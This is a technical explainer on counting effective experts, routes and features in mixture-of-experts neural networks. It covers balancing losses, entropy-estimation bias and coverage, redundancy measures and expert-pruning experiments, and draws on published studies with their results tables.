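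Training on more Hebrew would probably improve performance in any case, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from the wider use of experts. The training also included a loss that directly encourages balanced use. Without this loss, the routing stayed closer to the original model's, so the new text can't account for the whole change in the counts. The balancing loss made training unstable at ten times the chosen strength.

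Dead experts, which receive no tokens, appear to be avoidable even in layers with many experts. Wong and colleagues trained models with 1,792 experts per layer, running four per token. At most settings, every expert was in use, giving an expert coverage of 1.000. Coverage fell only when the router's learning rate was very high. But coverage is an order-0 measure, so an expert with a handful of tokens counts as much as the busiest one.

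### What a balancing loss enforces

Without intervention, routers tend to favour a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which can make the router choose it even more often. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective.

Veselý and Jitaru's penalty shows how closely such a loss can match an effective count. They average the weights u of the M experts over a batch and add

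λ × (Σu² − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

to the loss, with λ = 0.2. The sum of squared shares is one divided by the order-2 count, so the penalty depends only on the pooled order-2 count of the batch. It is 0 when the count is M and λ when the count is 1. Training with this loss directly rewards a high pooled count.

A high count after such training is weak evidence that the experts do different work, because a router that assigned tokens to experts at random would also have a nearly perfect count. Wong and colleagues prove that a suitable router can select every expert with equal probability even when the inputs are pure random noise, which contains no categories to specialise in. They want balance because an overloaded expert receives more facts than it can memorise, while an underused one leaves some of its capacity empty.

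Balance doesn't rule out specialisation either. For the router with four separate pairs, the penalty is zero on a batch with equal numbers of all four kinds of token, even though each expert processes only one kind. On a batch with only one kind, the router's order-2 count is 2 and the penalty is 0.43λ. The loss therefore discourages specialisation when applied to small, uniform batches, but may permit it when applied to large, mixed ones.

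Researchers have to compare routing between categories of input to detect specialisation. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) did this for domains such as code, dividing the mutual information between domain and expert by the entropy of the domains. This fraction rose in the deeper layers, while MaxVio, a measure of load imbalance, followed a different trend. The experts therefore showed clear specialisation by domain even where the total number of tokens each received was fairly balanced.

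Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured specialisation by type of word. They trained small English–German models with eight experts per layer and compared three categories: irregular forms, regular grammatical forms, and words that mark clause structure. They took the shares from the router's probabilities before selection. If the mutual information is in natural units, its exponential gives the effective number of routing patterns among the three categories, with a maximum of 3:

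| Router (same layer) | Mutual information | Effective routing patterns |
|---|---|---|
| random routing | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| untrained router | 0.027 | 1.03 |
| trained on English first, then German | 0.115 | 1.12 |
| trained on both languages mixed | 0.260 | 1.30 |

The differences between categories are statistically clear but small. Some of the association is also present with an untrained router, probably because similar words already have similar activations. The gap between the two training schedules is less reliable. With another random seed, the values were 0.089 and 0.113.

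A balancing loss can also fail to balance the quantity that matters. *EntropyMoE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that processes groups of bytes instead of tokens. Each of the model's 25 expert layers has eight experts and runs two per group. The balancing loss acts on the router's probabilities before it selects experts. The paper compares three routers, which receive as input the activations, a measure of how unpredictable the bytes are, or both.

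| Router input | Effective experts | Experts with at least 1% of assignments | Share of the two busiest | Prediction error (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activations | 5.94 | 7.84 | 55% | 0.8432 |
| activations and unpredictability | 3.70 | 5.04 | 77% | 0.8430 |
| unpredictability only | 2.59 | 3.12 | 89% | 0.8351 |

With the third router, the effective count was close to its minimum of 2 despite the balancing loss. This can happen because top-2 selection turns small differences in probability into all-or-nothing assignments, as in the example with probabilities of 0.13.

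The same router had the lowest prediction error, by about 1%, and the result held with a second random seed. Concentrated routing therefore didn't prevent the best performance in this experiment. However, the conditions favoured it. All eight experts began as copies of the same subnetwork, and training was fairly short, so using only a few may have hurt performance little. The counts also don't measure whether experts duplicate one another.

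### More experts in use without better accuracy

In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) tested whether wider use of experts improves performance. Their networks recognise emotions from recordings of actors, using text, speech and motion capture. The dataset has 4,936 utterances in four classes: anger, sadness, neutral and excitement. They trained the networks on 3,838 utterances and tested them on the rest, which came from different speakers.

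Both versions of the network end in a soft mixture of seven experts, with no balancing loss. The simpler version combines the three kinds of data with one learned weight for each. The other first uses cross-modal attention, which lets the network process each kind of data using information from the other two. The researchers trained each version with six random seeds and measured routing in three of these runs.

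| Measure | Simple combination | Cross-modal attention | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| normalised entropy, averaged over inputs | 0.241 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
| effective experts per input | 1.88 | 3.25 | 0.046 |
| accuracy | 66.5% | 67.8% | 0.646 |

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz emphasise that the entropy rose by a factor of 2.23. The effective count rose by a factor of 1.73, which better describes how many more experts were in use. They calculate an effective count for each input and average these counts, and they note that this gives higher values than taking the exponential of the average entropy. With the entropies in the table, the exponential would give 1.60 and 2.84 experts.

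A router that put nearly all its weight on a different expert for each emotion would have a per-input count near 1 and a pooled count near 4, so a per-input count of 1.88 alone doesn't show that the router has collapsed. The evidence for collapse is how inputs were distributed over experts. In the most extreme run, with 1.53 effective experts per input, two experts had the highest weight on 99.1% of the test utterances, and three never had the highest weight. In an example run of the simple version, one expert dominated three of the four emotions. With cross-modal attention, the four emotions were spread over three experts.

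Accuracy did not change detectably. The most collapsed run was the most accurate of the six simple networks, at 71.6%. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned complementary functions, so spreading the inputs among them brought no benefit and divided the training data.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Accuracy varied by 13 percentage points between seeds of the simple version, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions runs from −4.7 to +7.3 points. Cross-modal attention changed the input to the experts as well as the router, and it added parameters. The results do show that the effective count can nearly double without a large gain in accuracy.

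Veselý and Jitaru found stronger evidence that a high count is not a goal in itself. When they replaced the router with fixed, equal weights, usage was 100% for every input and over the whole dataset, but results were worse than with a learned router on all four of their tasks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding one router improved performance by about 20%. Learned routers used fewer experts per input but could match the weights to the input.

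A trained router may use very few experts even when the design allows more. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) trained layers of four experts to imitate a fixed transformer, using top-p selection with p = 0.7, which could select up to three experts per input. In one of their two main settings, the average number selected fell from 1.21 with 8,000 training examples to 1.03 with 800,000. In the other, it fell from 1.37 to 1.07. At the end of training, at most 3% of inputs in the first setting and at most 7% in the second used more than one expert.

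These counts are per input, so all four experts could still have been in regular use across different inputs. In Ghosh and colleagues' theory, running fewer experts per input reduces computation but not the amount of training data needed in the worst case, because every expert may serve some part of the inputs and has to learn its own function. The computation needed to run a layer therefore depends on how many experts are used per input, while the data needed to train it depends on how many are used across all inputs.

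## Counting routes through a 24-layer mixture of experts

In a network with several mixture-of-experts layers, each token follows a route, which is the sequence of experts that process it from the first layer to the last. With 24 layers of 16 experts and one expert per token in each layer, there are 16^24, or about 10^29, possible routes. An effective count of routes treats each route as a unit, whose share is the fraction of all tokens that follow it.

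### Why the layer counts can't be multiplied

Suppose a network has two layers and uses all 16 experts in each layer equally. Multiplying the two order-1 counts gives 256 routes. That product is correct only if a token's expert in the first layer doesn't help predict its expert in the second. If every token that uses expert 3 in the first layer goes to expert 7 in the second, and the other experts pair up in the same way, the network has only 16 routes.

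The chain rule of entropy covers the cases in between:

H(route) = H(layer 1) + H(layer 2, given layer 1) + H(layer 3, given layers 1 and 2) + …

Each term after the first is the uncertainty that remains about a layer's expert once the experts in earlier layers are known. It can't exceed the layer's own entropy, so the product of the order-1 layer counts is an upper limit on the number of effective routes.

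A measured rate of agreement between layers gives a lower limit than the product. Suppose each expert in the first layer has one partner in the second, and a fraction a of tokens go from an expert to its partner. The second layer then adds at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) + (1 − a) log₂ 15

bits, which happens when the remaining tokens spread evenly over the other 15 experts. At 62% agreement this is 2.44 bits instead of 4, and the two layers have at most 87 effective routes. At 85.6% it is 1.16 bits, and they have at most 36.

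### Sharing routers between layers

Those two rates come from *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), in which Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues trained language models with 0.9 billion parameters and 24 layers of 16 experts. In the standard design, every layer has its own router. In their best alternative, each block of four consecutive layers shares one router, but each layer keeps its own experts. Activations change gradually from layer to layer, so a shared router tends to route each token similarly throughout its block.

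The researchers ran 7.18 million tokens through both networks, recorded the highest-ranked expert in each layer, and tallied the routes.

| Quantity | Independent routers | Shared routers |
|---|---|---|
| agreement between successive layers | 62% | 85.6% |
| distinct routes observed | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |
| measured entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| order-1 count | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |

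Gu and colleagues conclude that sharing routers halves the effective number of routes. These routes are a simplification because they include only one expert per layer, while the networks run four experts per token in each layer. Counting sets of four would allow 1,820 choices per layer instead of 16.

The network with shared routers also performed better than the one with independent routers, with a perplexity of 12.29 versus 12.91 and an average accuracy on eight tasks of 49.6% versus 47.5%. However, only the network with independent routers used a balancing loss in training. The accuracy gap shrank to 1.6 points when neither network used the loss and to 0.6 points when both did. The loss may also explain part of the difference in route counts, because it encourages more even use of experts. In 16-billion-parameter models trained without the loss, shared routers did better on 10 of 12 tasks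 and raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 50.3%.

Another experiment suggests that a network needs far fewer routes than it uses. After 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, the researchers identified the most common routes in a network with shared routers and allowed only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 routes, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, which is about the same as the 48.7% without a restriction. The network had time to adapt to the restriction, so this doesn't show that a network could be limited to 500 routes after training without losing accuracy.

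### The ceiling set by the sample

If each of the 7.18 million tokens followed a different route, the measured entropy would be log₂ 7,180,000, or 22.78 bits. No sample of this size can give a higher value, although 16^24 equally used routes would have an entropy of 96 bits.

The figure for independent routers, 22.20 bits, is only 0.58 bits below this ceiling. Near the ceiling, the measured count hardly depends on the true one. The table shows the expected result if a network used a given number of routes equally:

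| True number of routes | Count measured from 7.18 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.93 million |
| 10 million | 4.66 million |
| 100 million | 6.84 million |
| 1 billion | 7.14 million |

The independent routers' count of 4.82 million is therefore probably far too low. The shared routers' count is further from the ceiling and probably less biased, so the true gap between the designs may be much larger than a factor of two. The agreement rates are consistent with a larger gap. Extending the two-layer calculation to 24 layers gives upper limits of about 10^18 routes for independent routers and 1.6 billion for shared ones, though the true counts could be well below these limits.

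A sample of 7.18 million tokens can contain at most 7.18 million of the 10^29 possible routes. Gu and colleagues don't address this ceiling or correct for it. They note that the vast majority of possible routes never appear, but treat this as a convenience that makes the calculation practical. They also describe tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible routes, though any sample of this size would give that impression. Their finding that some common routes mostly process punctuation or people's names is safer, because it doesn't depend on the total number of routes.

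### Why measured entropy is too low

The plug-in estimate of entropy uses the observed shares in the entropy formula in place of the true ones. Suppose a network has two equally used routes, so the true entropy is 1 bit, and we observe two tokens. The measured entropy is 1 bit if the tokens follow different routes and 0 if they follow the same one. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits.

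When there are many routes, most of the error in the measured entropy comes from routes that the sample misses, because they contribute nothing to the total. A route that appears once in a sample of n tokens gets a share of 1/n, however rare it is. Chao (2016), in *My Entropy ‘Pearl’*, explains that no estimator of Shannon entropy is unbiased for samples of a fixed size.

The standard Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the entropy in natural units, where m is the number of distinct routes observed and n is the number of tokens. It raises the count to about 7.5 million for independent routers and 3.3 million for shared routers. But m can't exceed n, so the correction is always below 0.5. It therefore only raises the ceiling on the count from n to 1.65n, here 11.8 million. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warns that such corrections can leave substantial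 bias when data are scarce, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

### Why order 2 is easier to estimate

The order-2 count is one divided by the probability that two randomly drawn tokens follow the same route. This probability can be estimated without bias by counting matching pairs. In the example with two tokens, the fraction of matching pairs is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, which is correct. If route i appears c_i times among n tokens, the estimated count is

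D_2 = n(n − 1) / Σ c_i(c_i − 1)

Simply squaring the observed shares would also pair each token with itself. These self-pairs would make the count too low, much as they lower the participation ratio.

The 7.18 million tokens form about 26 trillion pairs. Even with a billion equally used routes, about 26,000 pairs would share a route, enough for a precise estimate. Skórski (2026) proves in *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the order-2 count.

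Order 1, which is Shannon entropy, requires a sample much closer in size to k, the number of possible units. *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2014) gives worst-case sample sizes proportional to k/log k for Shannon entropy and √k for order 2. Only whole-number orders above 1 allow the smaller samples. An order of 2.001 requires a sample that grows almost in proportion to k, because pairs, triples and larger groups of matching tokens estimate only whole-number powers of the shares.

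Field data show the same pattern. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) calculated how the counts would change if a sample of 252 forest spiders were reduced to 168. The order-0 count fell by 14%, the order-1 count by 4% and the order-2 count by 1%.

The order-2 count is easier to estimate, partly because rare routes hardly affect it. If a single route carried 5% of the tokens, the order-2 count could not exceed 400, even with billions of other routes. It would reliably measure how concentrated the common routes are, but it can't replace the order-1 count for questions about rare routes. Gu and colleagues could compute it from their existing tally.

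### Singletons and sample coverage

We can also use a sample to estimate how much it has missed. Its coverage is the fraction of total use that belongs to units seen at least once. Alan Turing found that we can estimate the remaining fraction, which belongs to unseen units, by the fraction of observations that belong to singletons, units seen exactly once. He found this during the Second World War while trying to estimate the frequencies of rare code elements in intercepted messages.

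Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use beetle counts from two sites in Costa Rica. At the first site, 70 of 976 beetles were singletons, so coverage is about 93%. At the second, 84 of 237 were singletons, so coverage is only 65%. The first sample contains more species, 140 compared with 112, but the second misses much more of the beetle community at its site.

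In the routing study, the numbers of distinct routes alone limit the possible coverage. Every route that isn't a singleton accounts for at least two tokens, so with m distinct routes and n tokens there are at least 2m − n singletons. For independent routers, this minimum is 5.35 million, or 74% of the tokens, so coverage is at most about 26%. The next token would have at least roughly a three in four chance of following a route not in the sample. For shared routers, the same reasoning gives a coverage between 29% and 58%.

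Chao, Wang and Jost's entropy estimator uses the numbers of units seen once and twice to predict how quickly new ones would appear in a larger sample. With coverage of 26% or less, however, most of the estimate for independent routers would come from extrapolation.

### Rarefaction to equal coverage

Rarefaction means reducing samples to a common standard before comparing them. That standard should be coverage, because samples of equal size can still give a misleading ratio. Suppose one network uses 10 million routes equally and another uses 20 million. From 7.18 million tokens each, the measured counts are 4.66 and 5.70 million, a ratio of only 1.22. Coverage is 51% for the first network and 30% for the second. Halving the first sample lowers its coverage to 30% and its count to 2.85 million. The ratio is then 2, the correct value, although both counts are still far too low.

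Chao and colleagues show that comparisons at equal coverage satisfy the replication principle, unlike comparisons at equal sample size. The ratio is exact in this example because each network uses its routes equally often. If the distributions have different shapes, the ratio can change with the chosen coverage.

In the routing study, the sample for shared routers has higher coverage than the sample for the other design. Reducing it to the same coverage would lower its route count, so the ratio between the designs would rise above the reported 2.1. Calculating the new ratio requires knowing how often every route appeared.

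Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply this method to the diversity of claims in the output of 27 language models:

1. Prompt each model about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates such as a request for an essay.
2. Use another language model to break the responses into single claims, about 70 million in total.
3. Group claims that imply each other, so that each group is one unit.
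4. For each model and topic, calculate the coverage from the number of claims n, the number of singletons f₁ and the number of groups with exactly two claims f₂:

   C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

5. For each topic, randomly remove claims from the samples with higher coverage until all match the lowest.
6. Calculate the order-1 count of the remaining groups.

The formula in step 4 is Chao and Jost's refinement of Turing's estimate. For large samples, the last factor is usually close to 1.

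The researchers also counted claims in up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search. These samples had much lower coverage than the models' output, and they did not reduce the models' samples to match, so the search count is too low relative to the others. Even so, search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Comparing them at equal coverage would widen this gap.

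Coverage estimates depend on identifying singletons correctly. Wright and colleagues estimate that their grouping missed about 14% of the ungrouped claims that belonged in an existing group. Such errors create false singletons, which make coverage look too low and diversity too high. Routes don't have this problem because they can be matched exactly.

### Repeating the count on half the data

Anyone with the original tally can test for this bias by repeating the count on a random half of the data. Splitting by document is best, because tokens from the same text are not independent. If the count is much lower on the half than on the whole, it still depends on the sample size.

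For equally used routes, doubling the sample from 3.59 to 7.18 million tokens would have these effects:

| True number of routes | Half the tokens | All the tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.86 million | 0.93 million | 8% |
| 10 million | 2.85 million | 4.66 million | 64% |
| 100 million | 3.50 million | 6.84 million | 95% |

An increase near 100% means the count mostly reflects the number of tokens. A small increase is reassuring but doesn't remove the bias. In the first row, the count from all the tokens is still 7% too low.

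The published figure for independent routers fails this test even without the tally. Half of the sample contains 3.59 million tokens, so its count can't exceed that number. The count from the full sample is 4.82 million, at least 34% higher than the count from half of it.

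## Whether the counted units do separate and necessary work

An effective count depends only on how a network divides its use among units. A layer can have a high count even if some units duplicate others, no decoder can read its features accurately, or the network could lose many of them without harm. For example, the emotion-recognition networks of Hussamuddin and Fayyaz used nearly twice as many effective experts after a change in design, but their accuracy did not detectably improve. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether units are distinct, readable and necessary.

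### Including similarity in the count

Suppose a layer has four equally used experts that form two identical pairs. Every Hill number gives a count of 4, although the layer has only two different functions. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, generalise the Hill numbers to cover such cases. Their formula needs the shares p_i and a similarity Z_ij for every pair of units, where 0 means completely different and 1 means identical. For each unit, they first calculate

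(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

This is the average similarity between unit i and a unit drawn at random in proportion to use. The count is then

(Σ p_i × (Zp)_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different units have similarity 0, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. Each of the four experts has a quarter of the use and is identical to one other, so (Zp)_i is 0.5 and the count is 2 at every order. Since (Zp)_i is never smaller than p_i, including similarity can lower a count but never raise it.

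The formula can correct for feature splitting. When the largest of the six latents in the earlier example splits into ten, the ordinary order-1 count rises from 4.47 to 14.1. If the ten have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the other five latents, the similarity-sensitive count is only 4.7.

The Vendi score uses the same kind of similarity matrix in a different way. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced it to measure the diversity of datasets and generated samples. For n equally used units, it is the order-1 count of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by n, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other orders. The two measures agree on identical pairs but not on partly similar ones:

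| Similarity within each of the two pairs | Count from shares | Leinster–Cobbold count | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.67 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.11 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold count is one divided by the average similarity of two random draws. The order-2 Vendi score is one divided by the average squared similarity, so moderate similarities lower it less.

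Friedman and Dieng object that measures based on average similarity miss correlations between attributes. In their illustrations, coloured shapes have a similarity of 1 if they match in both colour and shape, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 otherwise. Two red circles and two blue squares have an average similarity of 0.5. So do a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The Leinster–Cobbold count is 2 for both sets. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, where colour and shape vary independently.

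The Vendi score can also end up counting dimensions. If similarity is measured by the dot product of two feature directions, the score for the pentagon is 2, although it has five distinct features. Like any count from a covariance spectrum, this version can't exceed the width of the layer. Counting distinct features in superposition therefore requires another definition of similarity, such as one based on how the features affect the network's output.

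### Redundancy among experts

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measured how similar the experts are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 64 and 128 routed experts per layer. They recorded every expert's output on sample text and calculated three counts for each layer:

- the order-1 count of the squared singular values of a matrix containing each expert's average output;
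- the stable rank of the same matrix, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest, and therefore their infinite-order count;
- the participation ratio of a similarity matrix, where similarity falls as the experts' means and standard deviations move apart. This is an order-2 Vendi score.

All three counts were at most 63% to 65% of the number of experts in every layer, or roughly 41 of 64 and 82 of 128. Wang and colleagues interpret this as substantial redundancy.

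The third count, however, depends heavily on a constant, c. Wang and colleagues divide the distances by c times the layer's median distance before converting them to similarities. Suppose 64 experts are all equally far apart. With c = 1, every pair has a similarity of 0.37 and the count is 6.7. With c = 0.25, the similarity is 0.02 and the count is 62.7. Because the distances are divided by their median, the count would also stay the same if every distance shrank to a tenth of its value.

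The other two counts fall when the average outputs have a common component. Suppose each of 64 averages is the sum of one shared vector and one vector of its own, with all these vectors equally long and at right angles to one another. The stable rank is then 2.0 and the order-1 count is 15, although no two experts are the same. All three methods also fail to distinguish two experts with exactly opposite outputs if those outputs average to zero, because the two experts then have the same averages and standard deviations.

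Cosine similarity is the usual alternative, but *Meta Expert* (2026) warns that it falls towards zero in high-dimensional spaces, and compares the experts' covariance matrices instead.

Combinations of experts can also be redundant when the individual experts aren't similar. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studies merged models, whose routers often choose different experts from the original model's. For each change of route, it compares the dropped experts with their replacements. The most similar pair had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the setting, but the layer's combined outputs under the two routes had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98.

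Much of that agreement comes from experts that both routes share. When random routes with the same overlap and weights replaced the original route, the cosine was 0.11 to 0.15 lower, but still about 0.75 or more. This drop is evidence that routers choose compatible combinations of experts, which no count based on similarities between pairs of experts would detect.

### Readable features and the packing degree

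A layer may represent a feature even if a simple decoder can't recover its value. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree to count recoverable features. They measure recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

The packing degree is the size of the largest set of features that meets two conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder of a stated type must recover every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

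Shi and colleagues apply this to the toy model's arrangement of two features in one dimension, where the layer stores the difference h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. As before, a ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active, and then it misses both. The average squared error is therefore p² for each feature, while the variance is p(1 − p), so

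R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At a firing rate of 1%, the ReLU decoder's R² is 0.9899. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.5 for either feature, however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of h. With a tolerance of 0.05, the packing degree is 2 for the ReLU decoder and 0 for linear decoders. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is 0 for both, since 0.9899 is just below the required 0.99.

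The two features fire equally often, so a count based on firing rates is 2 regardless of the decoder. It would also be 2 at a firing rate of 40%, where the features occur together much more often and the ReLU decoder's R² is only 0.33.

A layer with a packing degree of 0 can still have readable features. For example, a layer with 500 features at right angles has a packing degree of 0 because none of them overlap, even if a linear decoder can recover all of them perfectly. To measure whether overlap helps, Shi and colleagues compare a layer's reconstruction error with that of the best layer of the same width whose features don't overlap. At a firing rate of 1%, overlap reduces the total error in the example from 0.0099 to 0.0002.

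### Seven kinds of capacity and six levels of claim

The packing degree depends on the decoder, the data and the tolerance. Other capacity measures depend on different conditions, which is one reason their values for the same layer can differ. The table lists the seven measures that Shi and colleagues distinguish, each with the closest measure from earlier sections. Here d is the number of features, m the number of dimensions and k the number of features active at once.

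| Capacity | What it describes | Closest earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| overcompleteness ratio | features per dimension, d/m | squared Frobenius norm per dimension; ψ, if latents match features |
| feature capacity | the fraction of a dimension that one feature gets | the same quantity, in toy networks |
| Welch bound | the smallest possible value of the largest overlap between any two directions | cosines between concept directions |
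| linear-access width | the width at which one linear decoder can recover every combination of k features, roughly proportional to k² | linear probes for known concepts |
| sparse-recovery width | a width that is enough for decoders that search for a sparse solution, proportional to k log(d/k) | the critical width in toy networks |
| information-theoretic capacity | the number of messages a layer can distinguish at a given precision | the source-coding argument for F |
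| computational capacity | the number of functions a layer can compute, at most on the order of m²/log m for certain logical tasks | none |

For the tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model, the overcompleteness ratio is about 65. The Welch bound shows only that at least two token directions must have a cosine of 0.036 or more in absolute value, so having many features per dimension is compatible with very small overlaps between pairs. The width needed also depends on the decoder. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for sparse recovery but roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear decoder.

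Shi and colleagues also distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature by the evidence they require:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature better from the activations than without them.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's direction itself.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations.
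5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to develop it.

Counts of neurons, covariance directions and expert loads support none of these claims, because they don't refer to particular features. The packing degree and the probes in the graph-network study concern accessibility. The entropy measure can be interpreted as a number of network features only if those features have been identified, which a good reconstruction doesn't establish. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

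Being able to decode a feature easily from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, and the network may also use features that no simple decoder recovers accurately. Testing whether the network needs a unit requires an intervention, such as removing the unit.

### Removing experts by frequency or contribution

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts per token but keeps all of them in memory, so researchers have extensively tested how many they can delete. When a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router sends it to the remaining expert with the next highest score.

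*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) compares several ways of choosing which experts to delete. The simplest deletes those that receive the fewest tokens. The paper's own score, REAP, multiplies an expert's router weight by the length of its output vector and averages the product over only the tokens that the expert processes.

Suppose expert A processes 200 tokens with a router weight of 0.1 and an output length of 1, and expert B processes 10 tokens with a weight of 0.5 and an output length of 2. Expert A is used 20 times as often and contributes twice as much in total, but its REAP score is 0.1, compared with 1 for B. REAP would therefore delete A first, while ranking by frequency would delete B first.

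The table shows the accuracy of four models after the researchers deleted half of the experts in each layer, without further training:

| Model | Code, intact | Code, by frequency | Code, by REAP | Multiple choice, intact | Multiple choice, by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8% | 45.2% | 54.1% | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% | 30.8% | 51.5% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% | 1.0% | 61.9% | 75.0% | 69.2% |
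| Kimi K2 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

In the two largest models, the researchers could delete half of the experts with little effect on writing code, but only if they chose the right half. How they ranked the experts mattered less when they deleted fewer. With a quarter of the experts deleted, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 55.3% when they ranked experts by frequency and 55.1% when they used REAP.

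The multiple-choice results show that many of the deleted experts were necessary for something else. Which experts are deleted also depends on the text used to calculate the scores. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code, accuracy on code fell sharply, in several cases to 0%. A claim that a model needs half of its experts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

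Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, show that several existing scores are special cases of one formula. For expert j, with router weight g and output f on each token it processes, the score is

S = (1/N^b) × Σ g^α × ‖f‖^β

where N is the number of tokens the expert processes. Setting b, α and β all to 0 gives frequency, and setting them all to 1 gives REAP. Frequency and router weights turned out to depend strongly on the sample text. If the future task is unknown, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving both out and using the average output length alone (b = 1, α = 0, β = 1) or its square. Over four models and 16 benchmarks, these scores improved average performance by 4.0 points over the strongest earlier method. For a known task, they found that frequency and router weights can help.

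Wang and colleagues tested whether similarity adds anything to such rankings. Their two methods build up a set of experts one at a time. PEEP adds the expert whose average output best captures what the selected ones leave out, and DCEP adds the one that best represents experts unlike those already selected. Both give more weight to frequently used experts. With half of the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B deleted, the average scores were:

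| Choice of experts | General tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| intact model | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| random | 48.2 | 10.9 |
| frequency | 29.4 | 53.0 |
| REAP | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| PEEP | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| DCEP | 56.6 | 60.9 |

Choosing by frequency worked much better than choosing at random for mathematics, where the researchers measured frequency on mathematical problems. It worked much worse than random for general tasks, where they measured frequency on web text. On two of the four general benchmarks, the model scored close to what guessing among four options would give.

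The advantage of PEEP and DCEP over REAP is small, and two of the four mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so one answer changes a score by 3.3 points. Similarity alone isn't enough, because without the router's weights the average over all tasks fell from 57.1 to 46.1 for PEEP and from 58.8 to 51.0 for DCEP.

In these experiments, deleting a quarter of the experts lowered the average score on general tasks by at least 5.6 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8.1 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whichever method the researchers used. The redundancy counts of at most 65% therefore don't show that a third of the experts are superfluous.

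Rarely used experts can matter too. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost more than 10% on mathematics benchmarks even when it kept the most active 75% of its experts. In Wang and colleagues' test of the same model, deleting the least active quarter lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.8% to 36.5%. Deleting a random quarter lowered it to 9.9%, so how often experts are used still helps identify which ones the task needs.

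### Super experts

A few experts are far more important than their share of use suggests. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the massive activations in several models to a handful of "super experts" in the early layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts. If each layer used its experts equally, removing one would only reduce that layer's effective count from 128 to 127.

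| Model | Experts removed | Average score, intact | Super experts removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
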